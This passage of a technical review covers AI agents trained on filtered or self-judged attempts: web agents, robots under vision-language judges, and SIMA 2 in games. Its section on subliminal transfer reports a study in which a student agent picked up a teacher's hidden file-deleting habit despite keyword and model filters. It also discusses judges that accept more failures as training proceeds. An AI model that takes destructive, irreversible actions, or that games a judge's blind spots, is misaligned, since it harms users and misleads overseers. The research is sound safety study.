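Lù and Reddy found an even larger effect of the teacher's style. They also collected attempts from Gemini with a larger budget for thinking before it acts, and the judge accepted between 64% and 79% of these, depending on the site. The student trained on the accepted attempts scored only 24.4% on WebArena, down from 31.0% before training. Lù and Reddy suggest that with the larger budget, Gemini does more of its reasoning out of sight and writes down only a summary, which leaves less for the student to learn from. The two sets of accepted attempts from Gemini gave results 17 points apart, while removing the filter lowered the score by only 4.5 points.

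A successful attempt may also contain habits that work on only one site. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B on only the oldest version of their websites. The model then succeeded 23.0% of the time on that version but 9.7% on the fifth, down from 18.8% before training.

Some developers therefore filter for more than success. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for consumer hardware that learned from a larger one, Muse Spark. In its synthetic demonstrations, Meta removed false successes and also looked for bad steps inside successful attempts, such as faulty tool calls and poor searches of the agent's memory. It kept these attempts but did not train on the bad steps. In the notation of filtered behaviour cloning, the loss becomes

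$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c)\Big],$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a bad step and 1 otherwise. The bad step stays in the history $h_t$ of later steps, so the student can learn how the teacher recovered without learning to make the mistake. The PAE study tested a step judge only as a replacement for the outcome judge, not in this supporting role.

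Meta also excluded attempts that revealed which model the teacher was, so that the student wouldn't adopt the teacher's identity. A success filter wouldn't remove these attempts, because an agent can complete a task while referring to itself as Muse Spark.

In other cases, Meta transfers a habit on purpose. It instructed Muse Spark to share private information only where appropriate, then deleted the instructions from the recorded attempts and trained Muse Glimmer on them. The careful behaviour is visible in the data, so Meta could check for it.

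### Traits that pass through filtered data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention the trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A teacher model is told that it loves cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student trains on the remaining lists, without the cat instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it names the cat more often than it did before training.

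The effect largely depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning that both started from the same trained weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that make a trait stronger. Moving the model in the cat direction also slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student can therefore match the teacher's numbers better by moving in the same direction, which also strengthens its preference for cats. In a different base model, the corresponding direction affects the numbers differently, so training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student less in that direction.

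Later experiments support the condition but show that it isn't absolute:

- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by training on a more skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. In the strongest case it reached 59.8%, a gain of 32.5 points. A student from another model family, Nemotron, gained nothing from a Qwen teacher, although it could learn the task from direct training.
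- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama student in a few per cent, compared with none in 1,000 before training.
- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found small but statistically significant transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data or architecture.

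The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student's answers named wolves 50% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as its training, but only 13% of the time without that prompt, close to the usual 9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

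Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a student can pick up a dangerous habit from a teacher's attempts at agent tasks, which are very different from number lists. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for 400 harmless tasks, such as listing a directory. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest.

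The student then received ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across the three training runs. When the agents could carry out their actions, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the model without this training.

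The teacher and student here were both Llama 3.1 models, and Nief and colleagues found that number lists had no effect in that model. An agent's plans are much more closely related to a deletion habit than random numbers are to cats, so they may carry the habit more easily. Dang and colleagues also saw more destructive choices on average in every pairing they compared, including a Llama teacher with a Qwen student. That is weaker evidence that a habit can cross between model families, because some of the increase in the first test came from this kind of training in general. Tests with a control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions for the same tasks, showed that this general effect disappears once agents can investigate before acting, but the effect of the deletion habit remains.

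The keyword filter kept at least 397 of the 400 plans from each control teacher, but only 64, 127 and 245 from the three deletion-trained teachers. Each remaining plan looked harmless, and having a language model also check every plan did not prevent the transfer. According to Dang and colleagues, such checks can miss a pattern that appears only across the whole dataset. A developer who sees a filter discard most of a teacher's work on harmless tasks therefore has good reason to distrust the rest.

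## Robots that practise under a vision-language model

A web agent can practise on a copy of an online shop that resets after every attempt, but a real robot can't practise putting a block in a bowl again until somebody takes the block out. There is also no internal record of where the block is, only a camera image. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with SOAR, a system in which a vision-language model sets the tasks and judges the results.

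### One question, asked before and after

The model, CogVLM, couldn't be trusted to make up tasks freely. It might suggest opening a microwave door that the arm can't reach. For each scene, the researchers therefore wrote a short list of tasks that the arm could physically do, and CogVLM worked out which of them made sense at the moment. One was "put the green block into the brown bowl":

1. **Question.** The language model GPT-4 turns the task into a yes/no question: "Is the green block in the brown bowl?"
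2. **Answer.** CogVLM looks at the camera image and answers that the block is outside the bowl, on the edge of the platform. GPT-4 reduces this to "false", which means that the task is still to be done and the robot can attempt it.
3. **Choice.** Several tasks may be available. The system picks the one with the highest value of $\sqrt{\log(N+1)/(n_i+1)}$, where $n_i$ is the number of attempts at task $i$ so far and $N$ is the total for all available tasks. Since $N$ is the same for each of them, this is simply the task with the fewest attempts.
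4. **Attempt.** The arm moves for 100 steps, or 20 seconds.
5. **Verdict.** CogVLM answers the same question about the final image. This time "true" means success.

Once the block is in the bowl, taking it out becomes an available task, so a success sets up the next exercise. After a failure, the robot continues from wherever the block ended up. If CogVLM identifies no available task, the system picks one at random, which usually moves something and gives CogVLM a new scene to assess. The five robot arms could therefore practise overnight, with plexiglass barriers to keep objects on the tables.

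Because the same question does both jobs, one misreading can affect both. Suppose CogVLM mistakes a block in front of the bowl for one inside it. Before an attempt, this only takes a task off the list for a while, but after an attempt it puts a failure into the training data.

### What the arm learns from a wrong verdict

SOAR limits the damage by not giving the instruction to the policy that controls the arm. Instead, an image-editing model called SuSIE takes the camera image and the instruction and generates an image of what the scene should look like a little later, for instance with the gripper around the block. The policy receives the current camera image and the generated one, and tries to make the scene match the generated image. SuSIE generates a new image every 20 steps, five times per attempt.

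Only the policy trains on the practice data, and it does so by hindsight relabelling, with pictures as goals instead of the sentences that ACTRCE used. The goal becomes an image $o_{t+k}$ that the camera really recorded up to 12 steps later in the same attempt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+k})\big].$$

If the arm drops the green block beside the bowl and CogVLM mistakenly judges the attempt a success, a policy trained on language instructions would learn that these movements put the block into the bowl. SOAR's policy instead learns, correctly, that they lead from an image of the block in the gripper to an image of the block beside the bowl. Learning this may even be useful, since the arm still had to grasp and carry the block.

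The policy could learn from every failure in this way, but Zhou, Atreya and colleagues trained it only on attempts that CogVLM accepted, to concentrate on movements that matter for the tasks. SOAR therefore learns only from the failures that CogVLM mistook for successes. They list the use of rejected attempts as future work.

CogVLM probably accepted many failures as successes. The researchers labelled 546 attempts by hand and found that CogVLM had accepted every real success, but that its precision was only 63%. Together with its accuracy of 79%, this implies that it accepted about a third of the failures. These rates can't hold for the whole dataset of 30,582 attempts, though. CogVLM accepted 10,018 of those, or 33%, which is about what it would have accepted at that rate if the robots had never succeeded. The hand-labelled attempts must have been unrepresentative, so CogVLM's precision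 on the full dataset is uncertain.

Practice in each scene still raised the robots' average success rate from 28% to 57%. Before practice, the policy had learned from an existing dataset of robot demonstrations. The tests covered ten scenes, eight with objects to pick up and put down, one with a drawer and one with a cloth. The number of accepted practice attempts ranged from 46 in a scene with a mushroom and a blue bowl to 2,056 in the scene with the green block.

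For six tasks in three of the scenes, the researchers also used the same practice data to train a policy that received the instruction in words.

| Training data | Policy that receives a picture | Policy that receives words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier demonstrations only | 33% | 0% |
| Plus practice in the same scene | 58% | 32% |
| Plus practice in all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

The picture-based policy ends up better, but much of the difference existed before practice. The word-based policy started from zero and gained 32 points from practice in the same scene, compared with 25 for the picture-based policy. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues conclude that the picture-based policy makes much better use of the practice data. The last row supports this better, since additional practice data from other scenes helped the picture-based policy but not the word-based one. Even there, the word-based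 policy's decline amounts to two fewer successful attempts if each task had ten attempts, as the rounded results suggest.

A drawback of the split is that SuSIE stays frozen, so if it responds to an instruction by drawing the wrong block in the bowl, practice only makes the arm better at moving the wrong block. The judge still matters because it decides which movements go into the dataset, but the experiments don't show how well SOAR would work without this filter.

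### A robot that estimates its own progress

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) used no separate judge. They started with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on human demonstrations to choose the robot's next action and to predict how many steps remain until the goal. The second task needs no extra labelling, because a frame 12 steps before the end of a demonstration gets the label 12.

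Let $d(o,g)$ be the predicted number of steps from image $o$ to goal $g$. The reward for an action is the progress it makes,

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g),$$

and the attempt counts as a success once $d$ falls to a very small number. If a push reduces the estimate from 40 steps to 35, the robot earns 5. If the block then slips away and the estimate rises to 47, it loses 12. This has the same form as the reward in the Playhouse, where it was the change in a learned utility, but here nobody had to mark good and bad moments.

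A frozen copy of the model makes these estimates while another copy practises, so the robot's training can't alter the success test. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this test much more reliable than training the model to answer directly whether the goal had been reached. Perhaps this is because the model can learn about the remaining time from every frame of a demonstration, while only the last few frames show a finished task. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, the estimate changed as soon as the socket began to slip from the gripper, although the slip was barely visible from one camera and not at all from the others.

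Practice raised the success rate of real robots pushing coloured blocks around a table from about 62–63% to 87–88%. It took roughly 20 hours on three or four robots, with one person watching all of them. More demonstrations would have helped much less, since the robot did about equally well before practice whether it had learned from 20% or 80% of the original dataset.

The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which appeared nowhere in the robot data. A banana turns on the spot if the robot pushes it in the wrong place. In about eight hours on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the robots learned to push the banana at the middle or the tips. The model could still judge where the banana was, presumably because its earlier training on images and text had included plenty of bananas. In a simulated version of the block task, the choice of judge mattered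 a great deal. With estimates from a PaLI network that started with random weights, results varied widely between runs and improved little when there were few demonstrations.

A judge of this kind has learned only from demonstrations, so it may misread failures that no demonstrator produced. It is also limited by what the cameras show. In the peg task, no camera showed whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the researchers added a bonus based on the simulator's record of success, which means the result doesn't rest on self-judgement alone. They also report that success rates can peak and then fall with further practice, and suspect that the robot over-optimises the estimated progress. A developer who relied only on the robot's own estimates might not notice when to stop.

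### Accepting only a confident yes

Much better judges than CogVLM were available by 2026, but *RoboReward* (2026) found that general-purpose vision-language models were still unreliable in some robotic settings. When the researchers used several judges to train real robots, an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained as a judge led to higher success rates than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but lower rates than human verdicts.

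In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) let a robot practise inside videos generated by a *world model*, which takes a camera image and the robot's planned movements and shows what would happen. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts at each of five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks or scooping peanuts into a bowl, and 500 imagined ones. People labelled the real attempts. To judge the imagined ones, the researchers used Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled attempts from the first round.

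This judge output "yes" too readily when simply asked whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the model assigned the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. They labelled 40 attempts by hand to compare the two rules.

| | Accepted by plain yes/no | Rejected by plain yes/no | Accepted above 0.8 | Rejected at 0.8 or below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 real successes | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
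| 18 real failures | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold raised precision from 65% (15 of 23) to 83% (10 of 12), but it also made the judge reject more than half of the successes. The added precision is worth that loss for a robot that can simulate 500 attempts without moving. The loss would have been a bigger problem for SOAR, because each of its attempts took 20 seconds on a real robot.

The stricter rule should help most on the hardest task, drawing a circle, where the robot at first succeeded 22% of the time. Given the error rates in the table, failures would make up 70% of the attempts accepted by the plain rule and 46% of those accepted by the stricter rule, with its threshold of 0.8.

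Forty attempts are too few to rely on these figures. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 45% to 81% under the plain rule and from 55% to 95% with the threshold. If the threshold only removed attempts that the plain rule had accepted, it removed 11, of which six were failures. Removing 11 at random would remove at least six failures about 7% of the time. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Guo and colleagues also don't report training a robot on the plain yes/no verdicts, which would show whether the threshold mattered for the result.

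The complete system did well. The average success rate rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds, while filtered behaviour cloning on the real attempts alone reached 75.2%. (The abstract gives the first improvement as 39.2 points, but the detailed results give 40.8.)

When a robot practises inside a world model, the generated video may show a success that would not have happened in reality, and no threshold on the judge can remove this source of false positives. The researchers replayed the movements from 50 real clips inside the world model. When they had fine-tuned it only on expert demonstrations, it showed 11 of 20 real failures as successes. After they had also trained it on the robot's own attempts, including failures, it showed only one as a success.

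A threshold of 0.8 can also correspond to different actual success rates in different laboratories. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge that outputs a probability of success. On a familiar type of robot, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%, and its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 3 percentage points. On robots and scenes from outside its robot training data, the accuracy fell to 78.2% and the average difference grew to about 15 points. A developer who moves such a judge to a new robot would need some hand-labelled attempts to reset the threshold.

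Chen also tested the judge on the final image alone, which is all that SOAR's judge received. In the unfamiliar settings, it rated a random success above a random failure 78% of the time, compared with 89% when it saw ten images from the attempt and the final views from other cameras. Chen has not yet used the judge to train a robot.

### Good movements with the wrong instruction

A robot dataset can also pair flawless movements with the wrong instruction, an error that checks for clumsy or failed movements will miss. *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the instruction is "Place bottle in box", but the robot picks up a bottle.

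Ordinary tests may not reveal the damage from wrong instructions either. In one set of simulated tasks, the researchers gave 30% of the demonstrations a wrong instruction, and the trained robot still succeeded 86.2% of the time because it could guess the task from the layout of the objects. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object, such as the milk in a scene where training had always involved the soup, the robot succeeded only 15.0% of the time. This rose to 30.9% when they removed the demonstrations that their method had flagged.

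This method needs no judge that understands the instruction. It relies on most labels in the dataset being right:

1. **Compare.** Each data source, such as the head camera, the wrist camera or the record of the arm's positions, turns every demonstration into a list of numbers, so that similar demonstrations lie close together. The 30 nearest neighbours of a demonstration then vote for its instruction with their own labels, and closer neighbours count for more.
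2. **Check the average.** The method also measures how close the demonstration is to the average of all those with each label. It combines this with the vote into a probability $p_m(y)$ for each instruction $y$ and source $m$.
3. **Weigh the sources.** A source that can't decide gets little weight. With $C$ possible instructions, the weight is $r_m = 1 - H(p_m)/\log C$, where $H$ is the entropy. It is 1 for complete certainty and 0 if all instructions look equally likely.
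4. **Combine.** The final score of an instruction is $\sum_m r_m \log p_m(y)$. If the winner differs from the recorded instruction, the method flags the demonstration and suggests the winner as a correction.

Suppose there are eight instructions and 30% of the labels are wrong at random. If a demonstration of picking up a mug has 30 neighbours that all show the same thing, about 21 of them will have the right label and each wrong label will appear once or twice, so the right label easily wins the vote. The vote would fail if most people who labelled the data had made the same mistake.

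Holk and colleagues used a real robot to test ways of handling the flagged demonstrations. The robot had to focus on, approach, pick up and place a mug or a piece of paper. They again gave a wrong instruction to 30% of the 1,260 demonstrations. The table shows success rates in per cent, with 20 attempts for each stage.

| Flagged demonstrations | Focus | Approach | Pick up | Place | All | 95% interval |
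| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left as they were | 95 | 85 | 65 | 50 | 73.8 | 63.2–82.1 |
| Deleted | 100 | 100 | 75 | 40 | 78.8 | 68.6–86.3 |
| Corrected | 100 | 100 | 95 | 65 | 90.0 | 81.5–94.8 |

Correcting the labels produced 72 successes in 80 attempts, compared with 63 for deletion and 59 for leaving the labels alone. Correction was better than doing nothing, but the evidence that it beats deletion is borderline, because a difference of nine successes would arise by chance about one time in 20. Deletion's gain of four successes over doing nothing could easily be luck. The intervals reflect chance variation in the 80 attempts but not in the training run, so the real uncertainty is larger.

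The pattern across the stages makes sense, although each figure comes from only 20 attempts. Approaching the right object depends mainly on matching words to things, and cleaner labels help with that even if there are fewer of them. Placing an object precisely also takes many examples of the movement itself. Deleting every mislabelled demonstration here would remove about 380 of the 1,260, even though their movements were good, and leave around 110 for each combination of action and object. The loss matters less in a large dataset, which has other examples of the same movements. In the block-pushing experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues, even a dataset a quarter of the size gave about the same success rate before practice.

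Correcting labels only helps if the new labels are right. On a second real-robot dataset, with bottles and mugs, the method suggested the right instruction for 97.9% of the mismatches it found, and correcting the labels raised the robot's success rate from 62.5% to 77.5%. An older method, Confident Learning, was right for only 67.2%, and the robot trained on its corrections succeeded 60.0% of the time. With 40 attempts each, the intervals around these success rates overlap too. The researchers also inserted all the wrong instructions themselves, and people's real labelling mistakes may be less random and harder to find.

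When a practising robot fails at its instruction but does something else, the system needs a description of what the robot did, like those from ACTRCE's teacher, to correct the attempt's label. The method that Holk and colleagues used can only pick a description from a fixed list of instructions, and it needs several demonstrations of each. SOAR doesn't need a description, because its goals are camera images.

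## SIMA 2: Gemini as instructor and judge in video games

Developers can restart a video game from a saved point as often as they like, so practice is much easier than with a real robot. But a commercial game rarely lets outside programs read its internal record of who has gathered or built what, so a judge usually has to work from the picture on the screen. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent for such games, in November 2025 and published the paper a month later. The agent learns first from human players and then from tasks that programs can check. In the last stage, it practises in worlds not used in its earlier training, while Gemini models set the tasks and judge the results.

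The agent is itself a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a model fast enough to play in real time. It sees only the screen and outputs key presses and mouse movements, along with reasoning or replies to the user. Julian Togelius of New York University called playing this way "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Before any training on gameplay, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks that the team checked with a program, so it would have learned very slowly from practice alone.

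### Recordings of human players

Most of the training data consists of recordings of people playing, which the SIMA Team collected in two main ways. In the first, one person played freely and afterwards described what they had done. In the second, one person watched the screen and gave live instructions to another, who played. The second method is close to the setter and solver game in the Playhouse, except that the instructor had no character of their own.

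When the instruction comes first, the player's actions are a response to it. Free play that is labelled afterwards produces more varied behaviour, but the actions may not all have been aimed at the labelled goal. For example, a player might wander through a forest, chop down a tree on a whim and later label the recording "chop down the tree". The label is true, as in hindsight relabelling, but the player wasn't looking for a tree while wandering. The team cut most of the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each and trained the model to imitate them.

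People playing a game don't write down their reasoning, so Gemini Pro added reasoning and dialogue to a relatively small number of good recordings. The team also included moments when the player does nothing, so that the agent would learn to stop after finishing a task.

The team mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to preserve the model's other abilities, but this worked only partly. After the first two stages, the agent scored 15% lower than the original model on a test of competition mathematics and 20% lower on a test of advanced science questions. The instructor and judge in the last stage are separate Gemini models, so this loss doesn't affect them.

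### Practice with programmed checks

In the second stage, the agent practises with reinforcement learning. Each task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checks the result. The team put people into random game states and asked them to explore and suggest tasks. They also ran the checking programs over all the human recordings and made new tasks by pairing each completed goal the programs detected with a nearby game state. They then removed tasks that a person couldn't complete within the time limit, which should exclude the impossible instructions that wasted attempts in PAE.

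The paper describes its checks for testing in more detail than those for training. In research environments, such as the Playhouse, a program can read where every object is. In commercial games, it mostly relies on on-screen text, such as a message or a menu title. An agent might bring up the right text by accident while clicking through menus, so for many tasks the text must stay on the screen for several seconds. Some tests also allow the agent only a few actions after it completes the task. For tasks that produce no identifying text, the team had five people rate each video. *GTAGym* (2026) checks tasks based on game missions more directly, by reading the game engine's state.

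After these two stages, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, in the games it had trained on, and came close to human players. It did less well in ASKA, a Viking survival game that neither agent had trained on. Experienced gamers new to the game also found it hard, completing only about 32% of a sample of 25 tasks at their first attempt.

### Gemini sets the tasks and scores the videos

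The last stage replaces both the human tasks and the checking programs:

1. **Instruct.** A Gemini model receives the current state of the running game and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve from there.
2. **Attempt.** The agent plays.
3. **Judge.** Another Gemini model rates the video of the attempt from 0 to 100 according to a rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
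4. **Store.** The task, attempt and score go into a bank of experience.
5. **Train.** The team trains the next generation of the agent on this bank, and the cycle starts again.

The instructor can change the task while the agent is playing. The team can also give the instructor the agent's scores, so that it sets more tasks involving the agent's weak skills. In ASKA, the agent had trouble with the crafting menu, which looks quite different from those in its training games, and extra tasks involving the menu helped it learn. In the Playhouse, by contrast, people tended to give weaker agents easier instructions.

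The instructor uses the judge's scores to choose tasks, so the judge's errors also affect which tasks the agent gets. If the judge rejects successful crafting, the instructor will keep returning to a skill the agent already has, and it will move on too soon if the judge accepts failures.

To write the rubric, the team adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores matched people's preferences on a small set of attempts. For each pair of attempts at the same instruction, a person had chosen the more successful one. Such pairs can show whether the judge ranks attempts correctly, but they can't show where success begins. For any increasing function $f$,

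$$s_1 > s_2 \iff f(s_1) > f(s_2),$$

so changing every score $s$ to $f(s)$ leaves the agreement with people unchanged. If the judge halved all its scores, a 90 and a 60 would become a 45 and a 30. The better attempt would still come first, but both would now count as failures. Pairs also say nothing about whether a 50 for opening a menu means the same as a 50 for putting out a fire.

The SIMA Team collected yes/no verdicts from people on other attempts, and these could help set the threshold. But the paper doesn't report how often Gemini's verdicts agree with human ones, so we don't know what fraction of the accepted attempts succeeded.

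The number itself may also be hard to get right. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, a newer Gemini model for robots chose the correct one of five progress bands for a task 57.4% of the time, and correctly judged when to stop or complete an action 91.3% of the time. The model and videos are different from SIMA 2's, and the two tests aren't directly comparable. Still, judging from these figures, a verdict on whether a task is finished may deserve more trust than the difference between scores of 55 and 75.

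### How the scores enter training

The paper says only that the team trained the agent on its scored experience. The appendices list skill categories and give more examples of the agent's behaviour, but they don't explain what happens to an attempt after it is scored. The announcement adds that the agent can improve on tasks it previously failed, but that would be true with almost any training method.

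The choice matters. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at "Gather the berries" and receives scores of 20, 45, 55 and 90. Three common methods would use these scores as follows:

| Score | Weight if training keeps only successes | Weight proportional to the score | Credit from comparison within the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.29 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| 55 | 1 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
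| 90 | 1 | 0.90 | +1.49 |

If the judge mistakenly gives the second attempt 55 instead of 45, the first method, filtering, adds it to the training data with full weight. The second method raises its weight by only 0.10, and the third raises its credit from −0.30 to zero. Filtering is therefore very sensitive to errors near the threshold and unaffected by errors elsewhere, while the other two methods always depend on the exact scores.

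The SIMA Team also doesn't disclose the text of the rubric, the size of the preference dataset or the number of practice attempts. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether SIMA 2 learned efficiently or simply practised a great deal.

### Learning to play ASKA

The first experiment tested whether the agent could improve without the instructor's help, using a fixed set of tasks chosen by people. These included picking up sticks, going to sleep in the shelter, walking to the rain collector and opening the menu of the workshop hut. At first, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several generations of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more. It also learned to recognise a rain collector and put out a campfire.

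Scoring above 50 on every task doesn't necessarily mean succeeding on every attempt. If a task's score is an average over several attempts, six attempts at 80 and four at 10 would give 52. The average can also rise without any additional successes, because the rubric rewards more direct routes. This reward for directness also makes the comparison with people hard to interpret. Training pushed the agent to score well on the rubric, while the human players were presumably just playing. A player who got the berries might still lose points for stopping to look around on the way.

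In the second experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks. The team told it to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. To test the trained agent, they gave it instructions by hand and measured how far it got through the sequence of tools and buildings that leads to a player's first villager. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than SIMA 1 or the version of SIMA 2 that hadn't practised in ASKA.

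The agent never copied anyone playing ASKA, but people had chosen the skills it practised, and their preferences had shaped the rubric. The announcement's description of this as learning without additional human-generated data is therefore true only of demonstrations.

### Practice in generated worlds

The third experiment took place in Genie 3, a world model that generates an interactive scene, such as a city street or a forest, from a description. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* explains that the simulation responds to an agent's actions but has no information about the agent's goal. It therefore can't detect when the agent has found what it was looking for. Genie 3 also has no conventional game engine whose records a program could check, so the method needs a judge that can work from video.

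The team trained the agent only on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as finding a red mushroom. Most of the tasks involved walking to something. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The trained agent also scored higher than the original one on most of the test tasks.

This is a better test than the fixed tasks in ASKA, where the team measured progress on the same tasks the agent had practised. Going from a candy store to a forest shows that the agent didn't just memorise particular scenes. But Gemini scored the test tasks too, so the result doesn't show that the agent found more mushrooms. If the agent had learned that stopping in front of a brightly coloured object earns a good score, this habit would carry over to the forest just as well as real skill.

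Genie 3 also limits how long the tasks can be. The Decoder reported in 2025 that its worlds remain consistent for "multiple minutes", but later coverage put the limit at one minute. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor with sound and more advanced physics. Its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, according to Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. That is long enough for the agent to find a mushroom, but it needed an hour to build its shelter. DeepMind has suggested training agents such as SIMA in these worlds, but this coverage gives no results.

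### When the training judge measures the progress

In the fixed-task experiment, as in PAE's WebVoyager tests, the judge that supplied the training signal also measured the improvement. A formula separates real progress from a rise in the judge's false positive rate. Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate, $f$ the judge's false positive rate and $m$ its false negative rate. The judge then accepts a share $a = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$ of the attempts. If training changes the success rate to $p'$ and the false positive rate to $f'$, while $m$ stays the same, the share of accepted attempts changes by

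$$a' - a = (p'-p)(1-m-f) + (1-p')(f'-f).$$

The first term comes from real improvement and the second from a judge that now accepts more of the agent's failures. Only their sum appears in a chart of the judge's verdicts. The table gives an invented example with two possible outcomes of training:

| | Before training | After, judge equally strict | After, judge misses more failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
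| True success rate | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Attempts the judge accepts | 26% | 82% | 82% |

In both cases, the share of accepted attempts rises by 56 points. In the last column, 24 of those points come from accepting more failures.

The false positive rate can rise even if the judge doesn't change and the agent doesn't learn to fool it. Training discourages the failures that the judge detects, so a larger share of the remaining failures may be ones it misses. For example, if the camera angle makes it hard to see whether a campfire is still burning, the agent may keep failing to put out the fire long after it has stopped walking to the wrong hut.

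Independent human ratings of the fixed tasks would distinguish these possibilities. The team could mix videos from the first generation, the last generation and the human players, remove the labels, and ask people whether each player had completed the task. In the invented example, of every 100 attempts that Gemini accepted, people would also accept about 99 in the first outcome but only about 66 in the second. Even a small sample would reveal a difference of that size. The team could also use the ratings to turn the scores into success rates and to compare the agent with the human players without relying on the rubric.

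The SIMA Team could have done this. They already used five human ratings per video to test the agent in other games. They also compared SIMA 1 with SIMA 2 in ASKA using programmed checks. Some of the fixed tasks, such as opening the workshop hut's menu, look easy for a program to check. But the paper doesn't report how the agents that practised in ASKA performed on the programmed checks.

The shelter is therefore the best evidence that practice under Gemini works. The test didn't use Gemini's scores, and building a shelter in ASKA takes a series of steps that the game itself has to accept, so the agent can't succeed just by appearing active. Older versions of the agent made less progress in the same test, which suggests that the practice in ASKA caused the improvement.

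The test has its own weaknesses. The instructors could adapt their instructions to what was happening, so a good instructor could help a weak agent by breaking a difficult stretch into smaller steps. The instructors presumably knew which agent they were instructing, and the paper doesn't say how many times they repeated the test. A fixed list of instructions, with several runs per agent, would have given a more reliable result. The test also measures how well the agent carries out a person's plan, so it doesn't show that the agent could have worked out by itself how to build a shelter.

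### A similar method that failed

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of SIMA 2 by late 2026. Replication would be difficult because DeepMind released the agent only as a limited research preview for a small group of academics and game developers. *Player-1* (2026), on learning to play games from synthetic experience, cites SIMA 2 as a demonstration that self-improvement transfers between Genie 3 environments. The training judge's scores alone can't support that conclusion.

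A related experiment had a much worse outcome. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapted PAE to Game Boy games, using the open model Gemma-4-31B as instructor, agent and judge. If Gemma accepted its own attempt at a task, it returned to the starting point and tried again after the system pressed a few random buttons to vary the situation. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the accepted attempts from this second round. This model took over pressing the buttons, while Gemma continued to plan and check its work.

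The tests used ten games, including five sequels that the agent had never practised. Programs checked the results by comparing images of the screen. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Games | Before practice | After practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten, on average | 40.7 | 22.6 |
| Pokémon Red (practised) | 38.8 | 8.2 |
| Pokémon Crystal (not practised) | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| Zelda: Oracle of the Seasons (not practised) | 40.0 | 14.0 |

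Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model often misjudged whether it had completed a task. This is plausible, since the same model also had trouble locating things on the screen when it played. Another possible cause is a loss of general skills, since the model that pressed the buttons after practice had learned from a narrow set of attempts. The drop was larger in the unpractised games, which fits this explanation too.

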